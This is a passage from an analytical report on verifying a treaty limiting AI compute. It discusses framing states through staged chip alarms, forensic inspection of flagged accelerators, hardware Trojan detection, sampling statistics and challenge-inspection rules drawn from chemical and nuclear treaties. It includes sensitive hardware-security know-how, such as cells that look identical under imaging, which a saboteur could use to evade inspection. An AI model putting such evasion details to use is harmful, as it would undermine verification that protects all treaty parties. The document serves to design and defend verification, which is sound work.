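- **Misidentification:** In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Pentagon blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

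In the model, at most one potential attacker gets an opportunity to act, and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which may be misleading, and chooses whether to retaliate and against whom. It estimates each suspect's guilt with Bayes' rule:

chance that suspect *i* acted = *aᵢ* × *sᵢ* / (sum of *a* × *s* for all suspects + *a₀* × *s₀*)

Here *aᵢ* is the chance that suspect *i* acts, and *sᵢ* is the chance that its action produces this signal. The chance that nobody acts is *a₀*, and *s₀* is the chance of seeing the signal in that case.

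When an alarm is raised under a treaty, the suspects include the inspected state and anyone who might frame it. The earlier example had 1.8 real alarms and 20 innocent false alarms a year. Suppose saboteurs also stage 0.9 alarms a year. A new alarm then has an 8 percent chance of being a real violation and a 4 percent chance of being a frame-up. If technical checks remove 95 percent of the innocent alarms but none of the others, those chances rise to 49 and 24 percent. The possibility of a frame-up therefore becomes more important as the checks get better at identifying innocent faults.

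In the model, the defender retaliates if the benefit exceeds the chance that the suspect is innocent multiplied by the extra loss from hitting an innocent party. If the benefit is a quarter of that loss, the defender has to be more than 75 percent sure that the suspect is guilty. In the example, ruling out a frame-up would raise the chance of a violation only to 64 percent, which is below that threshold.

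Baliga and colleagues' main finding is that when one attacker is expected to be more aggressive, the others draw less suspicion and can attack more. If treaty members came to expect twice as many violations from the inspected state, the chance that a remaining alarm was a frame-up would fall from 24 to 16 percent, which could embolden saboteurs. The model also predicts that, other things equal, attackers will imitate parties that are more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to mimic. A state with a record of cheating and closely monitored chips would be an attractive target for framing, because an alarm there would be especially believable.

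Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in the model, but better detection can weaken it if the defender then confuses the culprits. In one example, Iran at first misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect all of them, but mistakes a third of them for Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate against either country. Israel's chance of attacking when it has the opportunity rises from 80 to 100 percent, and Saudi Arabia's from 50 to 100 percent. A more sensitive chip could have a similar effect if its new alarms were easy to stage.

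The defender does better if it commits to a policy in advance, but that policy need not be harsher in every case. In another example, the defender commits to retaliate more often after strong evidence and to stop retaliating after ambiguous evidence, which cuts the chance of an attack from 100 to 25 percent. This supports agreeing on the standard of proof before a case arises.

Baliga and colleagues assume in their model that the defender wants to punish only the guilty. But a treaty's executive council could include the state that staged the alarm, and that state would gain from a wrong finding. The researchers also leave for later work what happens when suspects can speak before the defender retaliates, as an accused state would.

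### When a guilty state says someone framed it

A guilty state has good reason to claim that it was framed. Baliga and colleagues describe this problem in suspected Chinese cyberattacks. Because many people already suspect China, other attackers have an incentive to work through Chinese computers, which lets Chinese attackers deny responsibility. When researchers traced the GhostNet spying operation to China in 2009, they left open the possibility that another state had staged it to mislead them.

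If guilty and innocent states both always claim to be victims, the claim has a likelihood ratio of one, and investigators learn nothing from it. Specific evidence that existed before the alarm is more informative, such as a prompt report of a break-in or a request to replace a damaged seal. However, a state planning to cheat could create such evidence by damaging its own enclosures beforehand.

The treaty therefore needs a rule on who has to prove what. A skilled saboteur who left no trace could get an innocent state convicted if the accused state had to prove it was framed. But requiring the secretariat to disprove every possible frame-up would let any violator avoid conviction.

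A workable compromise would divide the burden of proof. The secretariat would have to prove the violation with evidence beyond the chip's verdict. A host that claimed sabotage would have to cite specific evidence and hand over the custody records, camera footage and access logs it controls. The secretariat would then have to show why a violation was still the better explanation. The host would not have to name the saboteur, who might be abroad or have altered the chip before it arrived. If the host withheld records it had agreed to keep, the secretariat could count that against the host.

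The parties should not put the chips back into use solely because there is evidence of a frame-up, since nobody could yet trust the chips' reports. Leaving the chips switched off limits what a guilty state can gain by falsely claiming sabotage, but it also benefits a saboteur who wanted them idle. The parties could reduce that benefit by keeping a stock of verified replacement chips and supplying them first to hosts that have credible evidence of sabotage.

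## Examining flagged chips without exposing secrets

Evidence from meters, cameras and neighbouring chips can cast doubt on a verdict, but any physical proof of tampering is in the flagged chip. Specialists who examine it may also see a company's newest model, its customers' data and the accelerator's design. The host wants to limit what they see, while the secretariat wants to keep anything that could explain the alarm. Some tests destroy evidence that other tests need, so the specialists should start with those that alter the chip least and open it last.

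| Step | What specialists learn | What may leak | What is lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze and seal the device | Which chips are involved and what state they are in | The layout of the site | Unfinished work; memory contents if the power fails |
| 2. Record joint custody | Whether anyone could have swapped or altered a chip | Staff names and routines | Nothing |
| 3. Remove or encrypt model data | Whether a usable copy of the memory exists | The model, if the encryption fails | Evidence of the workload, if the host keeps no copy |
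| 4. Inspect the enclosure | Whether someone opened it | Weak points that an attacker could use | Usually nothing; the keys if a sensor goes off |
| 5. Read agreed log fields | Operation counts, rule version, restarts and sensor events | The size and timing of workloads | Nothing |
| 6. Image the chip without opening it | Added parts or changed wiring | The accelerator's design | Possibly keys and stored data |
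| 7. Open the chip | Altered circuits | Finer details of the design; any data still stored | The chip and its enclosure |

### Freezing the chip and recording custody

When an accelerator is flagged, the guarantee processor should stop its workload, block its network link and keep it powered on until the parties have dealt with the data in its main memory. That memory holds data only while it has power, so switching the chip off would erase the model and the best evidence of what the chip was doing. Letting the workload continue would overwrite the old data with new. The guarantee processor should also immediately send the secretariat a signed hash of its log, so that the host can't edit the log unnoticed before inspectors arrive.

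The flagged chips then need a chain of custody. For each server, both sides would record the serial number, rack position, seal numbers and time. They would also photograph the enclosure and sign the record, then sign again whenever the server moved. If the 1,000 flagged chips sit eight to a server, the two sides need to seal 125 servers, and they can leave the chips inside until a specialist needs one.

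The custody record has to cover the days before the inspectors arrive, when the host is alone with the chips. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters a data center and which devices they touch, and this would help fill the gap. Custody rules also protect the host, since an inspector could plant evidence or copy data. Cankaya suggests the host could insist on inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another.

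A host might also try to hand over a clean chip instead of the flagged one. If the flagged chip still works, the secretariat can check its identity by sending it a random number to sign with its private key. If the chip has lost its key, the specialists need the record of its physical features made while it still worked.

### Erasing the model or keeping the evidence

A copy of a flagged chip's memory could show that the chip was training a model, because common training methods store extra numbers for each of the model's parameters to calculate the next update. A finished model doesn't need these numbers to answer questions. But the copy could also contain the model itself.

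An enclosure that erases its keys when disturbed makes this conflict worse, especially if it also deletes all other data, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for preventing theft. An intruder who set off the sensors would then destroy much of the evidence. Designers could reduce the loss by storing the log and sensor readings in separate memory that survives the tamper response, and by regularly sending encrypted copies elsewhere on the site.

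One compromise is to store an encrypted copy of the chip's memory that the host and the secretariat can only read together. The guarantee processor encrypts the memory with a key made by combining two random numbers, then gives one number to the host and the other to the secretariat. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so copies from 1,000 chips would total about 80 terabytes and fit on a handful of hard drives. The drives could stay at the host's site under joint seal.

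The host could still block the inquiry by withholding its number. A third party could hold another share, so that any two of the three could open the copy, but both sides would have to trust that party not to collude. The copy is also only as reliable as the processor that made it, which may itself be under suspicion.

If the hardware stores hashes of a chip's memory before an alarm, inspectors don't have to rely on a copy made afterwards. Petrie and Aarne describe taking snapshots of the memory at random moments and storing their hashes securely in hardware. In a later audit, the developer supplies the matching snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The host can then wipe the chip after an alarm if it has kept the earlier snapshots. The host should add a secret random number to each snapshot before hashing it. Otherwise, an inspector who suspected that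 the memory held a particular file could hash that file and look for a match. But a hash can't restore a lost snapshot, so the treaty would still need a rule for hosts that say their storage failed.

Specialists could decrypt the evidence and re-run the recorded work in a jointly guarded room at the host's site. Cankaya describes how to control what leaves such a room. The host's equipment converts each outgoing light signal to an electrical one, then resends it as new light at a different time. This removes any message that the inspectors' device has hidden in the light or its timing. A splitter in the optical fibre returns a copy to the inspectors' device, which can check that the host hasn't changed the result.

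### The enclosure's fingerprint

Specialists would first look for scratches, drill holes, new glue and broken seals. A skilled intruder may leave none of these, so the enclosure could also contain a physically unclonable function (PUF), which turns tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint that is very hard to copy. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a conductive mesh inside the enclosure wall. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties, and drilling through one changes them.

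The parties can record such a fingerprint when they install the chip and compare it with a new measurement of the mesh after an alarm. The comparison also helps identify a dead chip, if the specialists can measure the mesh from outside. Temperature and age change the readings slightly, so the parties need to agree on how large a difference counts as damage.

The other way is for the chip to derive its secret key from the mesh each time it needs the key. If someone damages the mesh, the chip can't recreate the key, so it can no longer sign reports or decrypt its data. This works without a battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. An attacker with the right tools might also read the key from the chip's circuits while the chip is recreating it.

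If the key disappears with the mesh, investigators also cannot read any log encrypted only with that key, so the log needs a second key held elsewhere. Even a clearly damaged fingerprint shows only that something disturbed the enclosure after the last good measurement. The custody record has to show who had access during that time.

### Asking yes-or-no questions

The guarantee processor's log can help distinguish tampering from an innocent fault. Useful fields include the chip's identity, firmware version, rule file, operation count, restarts, clock changes and sensor events. The full log would also reveal when a company trained its models and how much computing it used. A device could instead read the log and answer an agreed list of questions:

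- Does the chip's identity match the register?
- Did it run approved firmware and the correct rule file?
- Is the log complete since the last inspection?
- Did a tamper sensor go off before the alarm?
- Did the operation count exceed the treaty limit?

The parties have to fix the list of questions before they know the answers, because a series of yes-or-no questions can reveal almost anything. Suppose inspectors know that a training run used between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP and may ask whether it exceeded any number they choose. By halving the range each time, they could find the total to within about 1 percent in ten questions. A single question about the treaty limit reveals much less. Asking that question separately about each of 1,000 chips would reveal more, so the device should give one answer for a whole group where possible.

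### Instruments that neither side trusts

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they try to confirm that an object is a warhead. Its radiation could prove this but could also reveal its design. Their solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation and shows only an agreed result.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Their instruments would check whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Inspectors would see only a pass or fail light. The three parties never concluded the agreement needed to put the system to use.

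Britain and Norway began similar work in 2007 to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could take part in verifying disarmament. They developed an information barrier that measured gamma rays and showed a green or red light. In a 2009 exercise, the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and the British the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium.

The host doesn't want to use a measuring instrument that the inspectors built, because it might secretly record the measurement or send it out. If the host builds the instrument, the inspectors worry that it will give a green light regardless of what is in the container. They also can't take it home to examine after the measurement, because it may still contain the secret.

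Inspectors could guard against a tampered instrument by asking the host for ten identical ones, choosing one at random for the measurement and taking the other nine apart. If the host had altered one, there would be only a 10 percent chance that the inspectors had chosen it for the measurement. But they would have to recognise the alteration, and Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". According to Cankaya, three decades of research on mutually trusted electronics for nuclear verification have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

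### A measurement that never records the secret

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to inspect nuclear warheads without relying on untrusted electronics. Inspectors would send neutrons through a warhead and count those that reached an array of detectors. Normally the pattern of counts would reveal the warhead's structure. To prevent this, the host would secretly preload each detector with the count needed for a genuine warhead to bring every detector to the same total.

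Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead would send 1,800 neutrons to one detector and 900 to another. The host loads the first detector with 3,200 and the second with 4,100. The inspectors then see about 5,000 in both and can't learn how the warhead's own counts differ. Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about 71 for a total of 5,000, and the host has to include the right amount of random variation in the numbers it loads. If someone had removed material from the object and 2,300 neutrons reached the first detector, the total would be 5,500, about seven standard deviations too high.

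To hide a fake warhead, the host might load the detectors with numbers that suit the fake. The inspectors guard against this by also measuring a reference warhead that they have reason to trust. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on which object. A host that had prepared one set for a fake would have a 50 percent chance of being caught. If the inspectors repeated this ten times, its chance of fooling them every time would be one in 1,024.

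This method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The detectors can work without electronics by using droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. In 2016, Glaser, Goldston and two other researchers tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes.

A similar comparison could in principle show that a flagged chip matches a reference chip without revealing either design. But a fake warhead would differ from a real one by a large amount of material, whereas a saboteur might alter only a few tiny circuits among billions of transistors. Random variation in the measurement could hide such a small change.

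Warhead inspectors need to determine what an object is, but investigators under an AI treaty would often need to find out what a chip has done, since a chip with flawless circuits could have run prohibited work under faulty firmware. A warhead's secret design also can't be separated from the warhead, whereas a model is data that the host can encrypt or take off the chip. The guarantee processor's design would be public, so it wouldn't need protecting.

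Another advantage with chips is that investigators can destroy some of them, because a data center contains thousands of the same model. No state would let a rival cut open its warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also notes that states let inspectors get physically close to secret nuclear equipment, which suggests they might allow the same at data centers if the instruments protected their data.

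### Comparing a flagged chip with a trusted one

A reference chip is useful only if the parties have good reason to trust it. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices for extensive testing. Technicians would check how the devices behave, trigger their tamper response and image at least some of them in detail for comparison with the design. The parties could keep other chips from the same batch under joint seal, as references for later disputes.

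The specialists would then run the same tests on the reference and flagged chips and compare their speed, power use and electrical response. *ChipletQuake* (2025) proposes a test for packages that combine several small chips, called chiplets. Circuits on one chiplet sense changes in the package's electrical impedance, which could reveal that someone had swapped a neighbouring chiplet or tampered with the base that connects them. If someone altered the design before manufacture, the reference would contain the same change and the comparison would not reveal it. At least one chip from the batch therefore has to match the published design.

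X-rays can show the wiring inside a package without opening it. Laboratory scanners have resolved wires 160 nanometres wide, but modern chips contain far smaller parts. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) describes a Swiss experiment that reached 4-nanometre resolution by combining many short X-ray exposures. The researchers imaged a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre generation, according to *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*.

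The experiment needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and making one image took 40 hours of data collection. The researchers thought an upgrade could cut this to an hour. But Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that X-ray methods at this resolution are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. Using a synchrotron would also mean taking the chip out of the jointly guarded room, so the host would want to remove all data from the chip first.

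Even X-ray imaging can destroy evidence. Some enclosures contain radiation sensors that erase the keys when they detect an attack, and a scan might trigger them. X-rays can also damage the chip or disturb stored data, so the specialists should read the log before scanning the chip. The images may also expose trade secrets. Levi and Aeppli write in *The Naked Chip* (2022) that a related X-ray method can reveal any trade secret or malicious circuit. For a proprietary accelerator, the parties could keep the images in the guarded room and disclose only whether the chip matches the reference.

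### What a microscope can find

Specialists will usually have to open a chip to find a small change in its circuits. They remove the package, often with acid, then grind or etch away material and photograph the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins thousands of images and compares them with the design. Analysts often sacrifice one chip just to measure its layers, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from hardware. Perfect results require several copies of the same chip, because a mistake in preparing a sample can be irreversible.

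*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested how well this works. A red team made ten changes to the design of each of four chips, and a blue team had to find them by comparing the design with microscope images of the chip. Each change added or replaced a standard cell, a small block of circuitry that performs a basic function. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the researchers altered the design files because they couldn't alter finished chips. The comparison is the same either way, since the software looks for any mismatch between file and chip.

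| Chip generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells and raised 517 false alarms. The false alarm rate was only about 0.015 percent per cell, but changes were so rare that just 7 percent of the flagged cells had changed. On the 28-nanometre chip, only 2 percent of the flagged cells had changed. Dust or debris affected 161 cells, so a cleaner laboratory would help. A person would still have to look at every flagged cell before accusing anyone.

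All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images with a better method and missed none of the planted changes. But they found that some cells with different functions look identical or almost identical in these images, most often at 28 nanometres. A saboteur who chose those cells could defeat this kind of inspection. Designers can identify such cells in advance and avoid them with little overhead. The treaty could require them to do this for the guarantee processor.

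Other changes may not affect the visible layout. Cankaya mentions an attack that altered only the impurities manufacturers add to silicon to control how transistors behave. Dorschel and colleagues note that special imaging methods can reveal such differences, but expect these methods to be costly and difficult to use across an entire chip.

### Whether this works on current AI chips

Published research on verifying chips is well behind current AI chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and B200 with 4-nanometre-class processes and some newer accelerators with 3-nanometre ones. A survey by Karadağ and colleagues found that most studies that stated a process generation covered chips from 180 to 28 nanometres. Only four covered the FinFET transistors that the H100 and B200 use, and none covered the newest transistor type. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify current generations.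 Their survey covers only public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do more.

Commercial laboratories have gone further than most academics. EDFA (2025), a magazine on electronic device failure analysis, describes removing layers from a 10-nanometre chip, though this is only the first step in examining it. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of just seven of the 30 studies that had published tools or data. A treaty laboratory would therefore have to prove its own methods before anyone relied on them.

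The chip's size is another obstacle. The 28-nanometre study imaged less than one square millimetre in 36 hours, while an H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres. At that speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer of an H100. If false alarms were as frequent per unit area as in the study, the software would raise about 300,000 of them. These figures are optimistic because the H100's much smaller features would need finer images.

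The guarantee processor is more realistic to inspect. Petrie and Aarne want it to be smaller and simpler than the accelerator, so the parties could make it with an older process that produces chips they can inspect with microscopes. The older process would limit its speed. They would ideally like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip such as the B200, so that it could double-check some of the accelerator's work. As another option, they suggest a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure might make alterations easier to spot.

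### How many chips to open

Opening a chip destroys it, so inspectors have to judge the whole group from a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with "cut-and-choose", in which inspectors pick the sample at random.

Suppose someone has tampered with 5 percent of the 1,000 flagged chips, which is 50 chips, and that opening a chip always reveals the tampering. By the same formula as for random checks of network records, the chance of finding at least one altered chip among *n* is roughly:

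1 − 0.95^*n*

This reaches 95 percent at 59 chips. The exact answer is slightly lower because inspectors never pick the same chip twice. The chance that all *n* chips are clean is:

(950/1,000) × (949/999) × (948/998) × ... , with *n* terms

The product first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 57, so the inspectors have to open 57 chips. They may be able to stop sooner, since with 50 altered chips in the group they would find the first after opening about 20 on average.

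Rarer tampering requires a much larger sample. If only ten of the 1,000 chips were altered, inspectors would have to open 258, and if only one was, they would have to open 950. They would also have to open more chips if their examinations missed some alterations. If each of the 50 altered chips had one replaced cell and inspectors detected only half of these replacements, as in the original study of the 28-nanometre chip, they would have to open about 115.

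Neither side should control which chips are sampled. Each could choose a secret number and publish its hash, then reveal the number once both hashes are public. A computer would combine the two numbers to select the chips. Because the hashes prevent either side from changing its number, the selection is random if at least one side chose its number at random. Inspectors should also open any chips that look suspicious after the earlier steps, but the calculation applies only to the random sample from the rest.

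If all 57 sampled chips are clean, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the group was altered, but that could still be dozens of chips. Whether that is acceptable depends on the alleged violation. At the example site's speed, 50 chips would take about 19 months to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but less than six days to reach the approval level of 10^22. For the lower level, inspectors would need a larger sample or other evidence.

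Imaging 57 guarantee processors about the size of the 28-nanometre test chip, at 36 hours each, would keep one microscope busy for 12 weeks, though several laboratories could share the work. Two laboratories can't split a chip as they could a soil sample, so a second examination would have to use different chips from the same group. The parties should therefore leave the remaining chips sealed in case one side disputes the result.

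## Requesting an explanation and calling a challenge inspection

Most of the checks described so far depend on the host, which keeps the records and holds the chips. If its answers leave doubts, or if the suspicious computing took place at an undeclared site, another state may want an inspection at short notice. An inspection exposes secrets even when the host is innocent, and an accusation is hard to withdraw, so it makes sense to try milder steps first.

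### From a technical query to a formal request

The first contact can be between engineers. The technical secretariat asks the operator about a specific discrepancy, such as why 125 servers reported a violation just after a firmware update, and the operator replies with logs or repair records. Nobody has accused anyone yet, so the operator risks little by admitting a mistake. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control recommend handling this kind of problem through a permanent consultative commission, where experts from each side meet regularly to clear up ambiguities.

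If the query fails, a state can make a formal request under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues. It notifies the suspected state and informs the executive council and the head of the technical body. The suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. This procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which allows ten days. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter deadline because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. In five days, the example site could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP 17 times, so waiting is safe only if the suspect chips are off.

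Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the suspected state has to answer with enough information to resolve the doubt and explain how that information resolves it. The MIRI draft calls only for "clarification", which might allow a bare denial. If the answer is unsatisfactory under the Convention, the requesting state can ask for further clarification, and the head of the secretariat may then convene experts to examine all the available data and write a factual report. After that, the requesting state can call for a special session of the executive council. If the doubt remains after 60 days, it can ask for a special session of all the members. Under the MIRI draft, the council may have the technical body compile documents and hold closed technical sessions, but these steps have no deadlines.

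Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have argued about whether a state must consult before it can request an inspection. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that China, Iran and Russia have held that it must. The European Union disagrees, pointing out that the negotiators weakened the wording on consultation from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". The MIRI draft could cause the same dispute. Its Article X lets any party request an inspection and doesn't mention consultation, but Article XI mentions inspections only after clarification has failed. The drafters could settle this by adding a sentence that says whether consultation must come first.

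Asking first also gives a violator time to hide evidence. In January 2017 international inspectors told Syria they would visit its Barzah research center in ten days. Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and ended up with more than five weeks' notice. Greengarden thinks Syria may have used the time to move or conceal chemicals. Under the MIRI draft, officials may watch a suspected site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but only once the council has called an inspection. In the five days before the council does so, a host could drive chips away from an undeclared site. The parties could close this gap by having the exit checks and a duty to preserve all logs begin when the request for clarification arrives.

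### Looking harder before going in

Baker and colleagues list several increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence. A request for clarification is followed by a focused investigation, in which the verifier applies its usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site. It might sample more chips and workload records, interview more staff, or assign more analysts and satellites. The IAEA does something similar when it re-establishes the physical inventory of a nuclear plant, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see the expense as an advantage because it gives operators a reason to avoid causing ambiguity.

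More sampling can clear a host as well as catch a violator. Suppose an alarm has a 25 percent chance of being real, and a violator would have to falsify 1 percent of the site's records. Checking the usual 30 records would give the secretariat a 26 percent chance of catching a violator, compared with 95 percent for the 300 checks in the earlier example. The chance of a violation falls only to about 20 percent if all 30 records are genuine, but it falls below 2 percent if all 300 are, and the parties may then be able to close the case without an inspection.

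The next step is to use methods that the treaty doesn't normally allow. A compliance test that usually gives a yes or no could release more detail, such as the size of a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output might leak an algorithm or some training data, although that would be far too small to contain a large model. People could also read material that only automated programs had checked before. The host's own staff would read it first, and in the most serious cases the verifier's experts would read the host's code. All of this requires the host's cooperation, and if the host refuses, the remaining peaceful option is to ask for an inspection.

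### Who can launch an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it very hard to stop an inspection. Once a state submits a valid request, the secretariat begins preparing, and the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The executive council can halt the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The council has 41 members, so this takes 31 votes. The requesting and inspected states can't vote but still count toward the total, so if both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to object.

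The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, reverses the default. At least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must vote for an inspection, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection requires consensus between the United States and China, the council's first members and, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), "perhaps ultimately" its only ones. Once both agree, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Each party's territory can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit by consensus.

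A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of the MIRI draft's wording but has a very different council. Five of the council's 15 members are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten are elected. Under *Article X*, a majority of the council can approve an inspection or change the yearly limit, which is again 20.

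| Treaty or draft | What an inspection needs | Fewest council members who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A valid request | 31 of 41 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 30 votes in favour | 22 of 51 |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | 8 votes in favour | 8 of 15 |
| MIRI draft | Consensus | 1 of 2 |

The default matters most when many governments would rather not take sides. If a quarter of a council supported an inspection, a quarter opposed it and the rest abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical treaty but not under the test-ban treaty or the 15-member draft.

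### When the suspect sits on the council

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. The chemical treaty solves this problem by excluding the two states involved from the vote, but in a dispute between the United States and China, that would leave nobody to vote. Excluding only the suspect would let the accuser decide alone, so each power could inspect the other whenever it liked, up to the yearly limit.

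Scher and colleagues accept consensus because they want the rules to reflect where power lies, and because an agreement is easier to adapt when few states have to approve each change. The accuser would also still have some information after a veto, since the technical body must give both governments everything it has and each government would run its own intelligence effort. Declared clusters would be under continuous on-site verification, so a challenge inspection would matter most at undeclared sites. But each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions, so a suspect might block milder measures, including an order to switch off chips that nobody can verify.

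Vetoing an inspection would make a state look guilty, but an innocent state might also use the veto to protect its secrets. Suppose a guilty state would veto an inspection 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 30 percent of the time. A veto would then have a likelihood ratio of three, which would raise a 25 percent chance that the alarm was real to 50 percent. The accuser would be more worried but still would not know whether the alarm was real.

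It could also still legally use force. Article XII of the draft lets a single state take military action as a last resort if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, and MIRI says the council's role is to review whether the action was justified. A state could therefore bomb a data center that it had no right to inspect. The authors hope the deadlines are short enough for states to wait for a ruling, but states have little reason to wait for a ruling that the suspect can veto.

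Treaties between two rivals have usually avoided voting on each inspection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 Uppsala University essay by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared sites without the other's consent to each one. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 could become a similar quota, which the United States and China could each use without a vote. Each would have to accept that the other might use some of its quota for spying.

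The 15-member council also removes the veto, but the draft doesn't stop the suspect from voting, and an accuser has to find seven other governments willing to support it against a great power. The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty under which smaller states could outvote them on access to their most sensitive sites.

### Why nobody has used the chemical treaty's inspections

Making challenge inspections easy to request hasn't been enough to get states to use them. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) reports that no member had requested one by 2021, 24 years after the convention took effect. There were many accusations. For example, Greengarden cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government.

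In April 2018, after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites. Seventy-six of them hit the Barzah center. Inspectors had visited the center twice the year before, under a separate decision by the executive council, and had reported no sign of prohibited activity, although they had not seen every area on the first visit. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead of striking. The council probably could not have blocked the request, since 11 members were enough to prevent a block and at least 12 had condemned Syria and supported the strikes.

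Greengarden describes several other reasons for a state to hold back:

- **Intelligence:** The request has to include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose a source. In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding thousands of tons of chemical agent but never asked for an inspection, and one expert suggested that it didn't want to reveal its evidence.
- **Retaliation:** The accused state can request an inspection of the accuser.
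- **A clean result:** If inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can claim that they have cleared it.
- **Refusal:** Syria might simply have kept the inspectors out, which would have damaged the whole system.

States and international organisations created new bodies for Syria instead. One was a fact-finding mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. Bertha warns that each year of disuse makes the first challenge inspection harder to request, because governments and the media will expect more of it. A first inspection that ended without a clear answer could then discredit the whole procedure.

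A compute treaty would ease the first of these problems at declared sites. The evidence would come from the treaty's own chips and meters, so a state could cite it without exposing a spy. The problem would remain at undeclared sites, because suspicions there would probably rest on satellite images, intercepted messages or an informant. Greengarden suggests that several states make a request together, so that no single state attracts retaliation. The parties could also hold a few short-notice inspections every year at sites chosen by lot. Inspectors would get practice, hosts would get used to visits, and a visit would no longer amount to an accusation.

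### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA found it easier to request an inspection in North Korea than to carry one out. In 1992 North Korea declared how much plutonium it had produced, but the agency's analyses suggested that the country had made more. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that appeared to store nuclear waste, which might have revealed the true amount. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection, its procedure for visiting places that routine inspections don't cover. North Korea said that the sites were military and refused.

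On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board found the country in noncompliance on 1 April and referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but the special inspection never took place.

A vote to inspect therefore gives inspectors only a legal right to enter. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and could also establish a presumption that the state is hiding a more serious one. The council could then act on the refusal without first proving what was inside the building. The treaty would also need a rule for withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, while the MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and obliges the departing state to cooperate with steps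 to ensure that it can't go on to build superintelligence. A state that had already turned inspectors away might ignore that obligation as well.

### Letting the data call the inspection

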